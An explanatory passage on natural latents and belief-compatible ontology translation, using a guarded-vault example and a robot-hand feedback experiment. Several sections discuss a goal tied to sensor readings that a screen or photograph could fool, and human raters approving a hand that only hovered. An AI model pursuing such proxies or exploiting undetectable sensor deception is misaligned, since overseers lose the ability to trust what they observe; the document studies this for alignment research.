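Real concepts seldom meet the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall with entropy, H(Λ | X), which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after someone sees X. It is zero if X fixes Λ. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short proof of the approximate result. If Λ is Alice's latent and B is Bob's, then

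H(Λ | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

The first term on the right is the information the observables still share once someone knows B. Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only a small error in the translation.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Before the first flip, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. Let Λ be the side that came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines Λ, and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

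A rough estimate gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6% of the possible biases, and each bias in it leaves about one bit of uncertainty, so the average over all possible biases is about 0.06 bits. By the formula, someone who knew the bias would therefore have at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

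The winning side is not a good natural latent, because the batches share more than that. If the first has 900 heads, the second probably has about 900 too. The exact bias accounts for what the batches share, but no batch is enough to recover it exactly. Coarser rounding makes the bias easier to recover but leaves more of what the batches share unexplained. Larger batches also make it easier to recover, since a single flip gives very little information about the bias.

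### One camera, and every sensor

To see whether a sensory proxy is a natural latent, suppose sensors report whether a diamond is in a vault, and the diamond is there half the time. For each candidate latent, the table gives the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors, in bits. A lower total means a more natural latent. These calculations are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

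| Sensors | "The diamond is there" | "The camera shows a diamond" |
|---|---|---|
| A camera and a scale, each wrong 1 time in 100 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Two groups of three sensors, each sensor wrong 1 time in 10 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| All sensors always agree, but 1 in 100 reports of a diamond is a perfect deception | 0.12 | 0 |

In the first row, the camera's reading passes the test about as well as the diamond does. The camera determines its own reading exactly, and the scale nearly always matches it. The two latents are almost the same variable in these conditions, so the test barely distinguishes them.

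The camera does much worse in the second row. The group without the camera can't predict the camera's mistakes, and the camera's reading leaves out what its two neighbours share with the other group. Redundancy therefore rules out a goal that depends on the quirks of one sensor, if the sensors make different mistakes often enough. But "what most of the sensors report" would still be hard to distinguish from the diamond. In the corridor, for example, a screen that fooled most of the sensors got full value.

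When all the sensors give the same reading, that reading meets both conditions perfectly, and the diamond meets neither. Redundancy fails for the diamond because no sensor can show whether a report of a diamond is one of the deceptions. Mediation fails because the sensors' readings match more closely than the diamond's presence can explain. The theorem covers only what the observables determine, so it does not cover a deception that no sensor can detect. One reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* made the general point that people often care about things that the usual sensor readings do not determine.

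But the observables don't have to be sensors. In the example of the stone on the tray, they could be two halves of the stone's 1,000 atomic sites. If the stone has a 50% chance of being a diamond, the total error is practically zero for the count of bonds, 0.03 bits for the camera's reading and 0.16 bits for site 613. The conditions then select the intended mapping, whereas description length selected the camera. Putting a photograph in front of the lens would increase the camera's error but not the count's.

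The theorem does not apply here because the agent's old model had no atomic sites, and so made no predictions about them for the new model to match. An agent could still prefer natural latents when it searches its new model. Somebody would also have to tell the agent which sites to look at, which requires having already translated part of the goal.

### Near agreement is not enough

The guarantee still holds when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail when the agents disagree slightly about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ (about one in a quadrillion), so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions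 is only about 50 bits, far less than the message's million. Yet the whole message is a natural latent for Alice, while Bob has a natural latent that contains no information.

Some readers thought this was appropriate, since one clever experiment can rightly overturn a theory and its concepts. But it makes the theorem harder to apply to a guarded vault, where a person and a capable AI might agree about nearly every reading but disagree about the rare ones in which somebody tampers with the sensors. Wentworth and Lorell have another version of the theory, based on Solomonoff's work on prediction, that tolerates such disagreement.

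Exact recovery is also a strict demand. A looser, *stochastic* condition requires only that, once one observable is known, the other adds nothing about the latent. Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. It also contained a proof that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, one that meets the strict conditions exists too, with a bounded increase in error. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report finding a fatal flaw in that proof after working through it for about 20 hours.

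In August 2026, Lorell's *Redux* gave a computer-checked proof, written with the help of language models, that any stochastic latent guarantees a strict one with at most 1,771 times the total error. Contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, and the smallest possible factor appears to be about 2. At a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a strict one with a total error of at most 0.096 bits.

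Another criticism is that there are too many natural latents. In Robert Adragna's example, "dog" is natural over a whole collection of dogs, but the grey dogs with three legs share extra properties and so have their own natural latent, as does every other subset. Naturalness can therefore rule out some bad concepts, but it doesn't determine which of the good ones a goal is about.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation sorts many latents at once by which observables each one contributes to. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. In a perfect condensation, one agent can work out each latent in the other's model from the matching latent in its own and the broader latents above it. As *Condensation and Relevance* explains, condensation, like natural latents, starts from agreement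 about things like instrument readings, so it offers no more protection against a deception that fools every instrument.

### Translating beliefs as well as facts

People sometimes misunderstand what their instruments show. In an early experiment on human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that developers who knew what these people believed could treat the approval as evidence that grasping, rather than hovering, is good.

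In their theory, a person describes events by the strengths of certain features. One list of numbers gives the actual strengths in a course of events, and another gives the person's beliefs about those strengths after an observation. The person's score for an observation is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by how much the person values that feature.

Suppose a person values valid code at 1 and a security flaw at −5. The person misses the flaw in a valid program and gives the program a score of 1. If people miss every flaw they are shown, developers can't learn from the scores how much people dislike flaws, and might infer that flaws are good. If the person then notices the flaw in a second valid program and gives it a score of −4, developers can infer that the person values a flaw at −5, but only if they know that the person missed the flaw in the first program.

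Developers rarely know a person's exact features, so Lang and Forré ask when an AI's features could be used instead. A *linear ontology translation* is a fixed set of weights Ψ that turns the AI's features λ̂ into the person's features λ by weighted sums, so that Ψλ̂ = λ for every possible course of events. It is *belief-compatible* if the same weights also satisfy Ψε̂ = ε for every observation, where ε is the features the person concludes are present and ε̂ is the AI's account of that conclusion.

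The vault is a small example that is not in the paper. Suppose the AI has two features, "the picture shows a diamond" and "the diamond is in the vault", with weights a and b. The person has one feature, "the diamond is safe".

| Case | AI's "picture" | AI's "diamond" | Person's "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A theft hidden by a photograph: what happened | 1 | 0 | 0 |
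| The same theft: what the person believes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary day requires only that a + b = 1, so all the weight could be on the picture. The theft requires a = 0, so all the weight must be on the diamond. These weights also satisfy the last row, but only because the AI describes the person's mistake as a belief that the diamond is there. If the AI described the person's belief as "picture 1, diamond 0", the last row would require a = 1, and no weights would satisfy every row.

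The definition therefore requires that every concept the person cares about be a weighted sum of the AI's features, and that the AI describe people's mistaken beliefs in the same features it uses for facts.

Lang and Forré prove that when such a translation exists, the AI's features can express every set of values and scores that the person's features can. If, in addition, only one way of valuing events fits the person's scores, developers can recover the person's values without knowing the person's features.

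Restricting the possible values can help make the answer unique. In one example, a hand presses a button on a grid of four squares, and a person watching from below can't tell the upper squares from the lower ones. A reward for one press and an equal penalty for its mirror image cancel out in the person's scores, so feedback can't rule out that combination. The ambiguity disappears if we assume the person doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored.

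The definition excludes the proxy because it covers every course of events, including thefts that nobody notices. But checking the middle row of the vault table requires knowing that the diamond was gone. Wentworth and Lorell can prove that a translation exists, but only for what the observables determine. Lang and Forré's definition goes beyond the observables, but someone still has to show that a translation meeting it exists.

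### Evidence from trained networks

Lang and Forré suggest building the AI's side of the translation from large pretrained models, but did not test this. They are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, tools that use linear maps to turn a network's activity into features people can interpret. But these features have often turned out to be vaguer than they first seemed. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams mapping the same AI got different results, and a feature that researchers took to mean "God" could respond to text unrelated to religion.

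Whether a concept is a weighted sum of a network's features also depends on the network's design and training. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) trained small image networks on the shapes and colours of objects. Networks with more layers represented these properties more linearly, while larger starting weights made the representations less linear. So a linear translation might exist for one network but not for another that does the same task.

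There is a more favourable theoretical result for deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that such networks, even with different sizes and different training data, learn the same representation up to a rotation when trained by the usual method. A rotation is a linear map, so a linear translation between them would exist. The proof also suggests at least six ways this can fail.

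*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tried to recover the high-level variables in a small network that tests whether numbers are divisible, without proposing the variables in advance. One recovered variable had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the researchers expected. Two other concepts reached 0.55 and 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for the controls. A low correlation is hard to interpret because the network may have used a different method, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing the recovered variables reliably changes what a network does on complex tasks.

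These experiments concern related ideas, but none of them checks mediation and redundancy in a trained network. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different minds often arrive at the same concepts, such as babies learning new words from a handful of examples and engineers merging separately trained networks. But shared training data could explain much of the similarity between networks, and two networks trained on the same photographs might share a concept of how diamonds look on camera as easily as a concept of diamonds.

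A reader of the forum version asked about applications to AI safety and was told that anyone applying the results directly to language models is probably very confused. In *The Plan*, their 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as a foothold and write that they now mainly work on finding the next one.
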